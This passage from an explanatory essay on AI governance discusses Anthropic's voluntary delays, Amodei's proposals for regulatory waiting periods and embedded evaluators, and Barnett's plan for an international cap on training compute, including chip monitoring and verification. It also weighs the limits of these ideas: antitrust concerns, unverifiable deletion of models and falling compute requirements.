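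Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is still doing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay. Dozens of engineers have also moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but this is only weak evidence that investors were unworried about the delay, because index funds were due to buy the shares that evening anyway.

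Critics question how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when pretraining starts. In October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month and listed slower progress than its competitors' among the risks. Meanwhile, it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Holding back Mythos from February to June was probably a bigger sacrifice because, by Amodei's account, it used up much of a several-month lead.

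Amodei hopes that such choices will spread through his "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then copy the race for capability along with the safety practices. Recruitment may well spread good habits that cost little, but it seems much less likely to persuade a rival to give up a profitable skill.

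### Could everyone withhold together?

Companies could agree to withhold a skill, but competition law may prevent this, because rivals who agree not to sell something can look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading companies that working together on safety would draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators. Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what is allowed. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI could keep that promise more easily if regulators had said they would not object.

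A law would bind companies that don't want to cooperate. Amodei proposes that regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that passes certain capability levels and lacks safety measures to match. He does not specify the levels. He would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the wait as 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days.

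Such a wait would temporarily restrict AI research inside the company that built the model. It would fill an important gap, since few existing restrictions apply to the developer. But compliance would be hard to check, because safety research is exempt and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. To help with checking, Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with much the same access as an employee, as supervisors do in some banks. The evaluators could see what the models do, but somebody would still have to decide which experiments count as safety research.

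A national law also doesn't apply to foreign companies. Amodei would combine it with limits on AI chip exports and seek an agreement with China as far as either side could verify it.

An international agreement might work better if it limited how models are trained instead of listing forbidden skills, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can prove that a model cannot hack. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agreement in which governments ban training above a set amount of computation and gather large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They also restrict research that would make the limit easier to get around. People could keep using existing models that were not already dangerous. The agreement would prevent anyone from training a model capable enough to have dangerous skills, but it would also prevent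 many useful skills.

The agreement has to be in place before anyone trains the dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running it takes only a few. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. A country that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

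Rival governments would also have to let inspectors look for hidden chips and secret research, perhaps on military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust, but missiles are easier to find and count than research programmes.

Promises alone would probably not reassure anyone. Patell and Guest explain that states usually make promises believable by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking them, for example by announcing them publicly and putting their reputation at risk. Powerful AI could make the prize so large that this harm looks trivial, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was ready to break its word. A sincere government might also lose an election or change its mind once it had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals doubt that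 such power is possible, because those rivals need less reassurance.

**Hardware** could enforce limits without relying on trust. New chips could be designed to work only after confirming their location, and monitoring equipment could detect a forbidden training run. In principle, monitors could also check that chips run only approved models. Barnett notes that these tools would have to withstand attacks by governments, and that current work has not got far beyond prototypes. The tools also would not restrict smuggled chips that lack them. As a last resort, inspectors could confirm that the chips were switched off, but then nobody could use them for anything.

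Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit on computation. By the estimates Barnett cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slow rate, and less than one at the fast rate. This range is too wide to predict how long such a limit would last without restrictions on research.

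Barnett concludes from these problems that governments should act before they are sure they want to restrain AI. Once they have spread, better training methods and dangerous models are almost impossible to take back, and chips are hard to find. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so governments may recognise it only after they have passed it. He would have them start now by tracking chips, developing monitoring equipment and making companies report what their models can do.

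Barnett argues from what could go wrong, which doesn't establish that restraint will ever be necessary. Someone who finds power-seeking as unlikely as Thorstad does may see little value in keeping the option open. Some of the measures are also more burdensome than others. A register of large chip stocks would inconvenience very few people, but Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from a few large companies. That would make AI easier to control partly by giving those companies more power.
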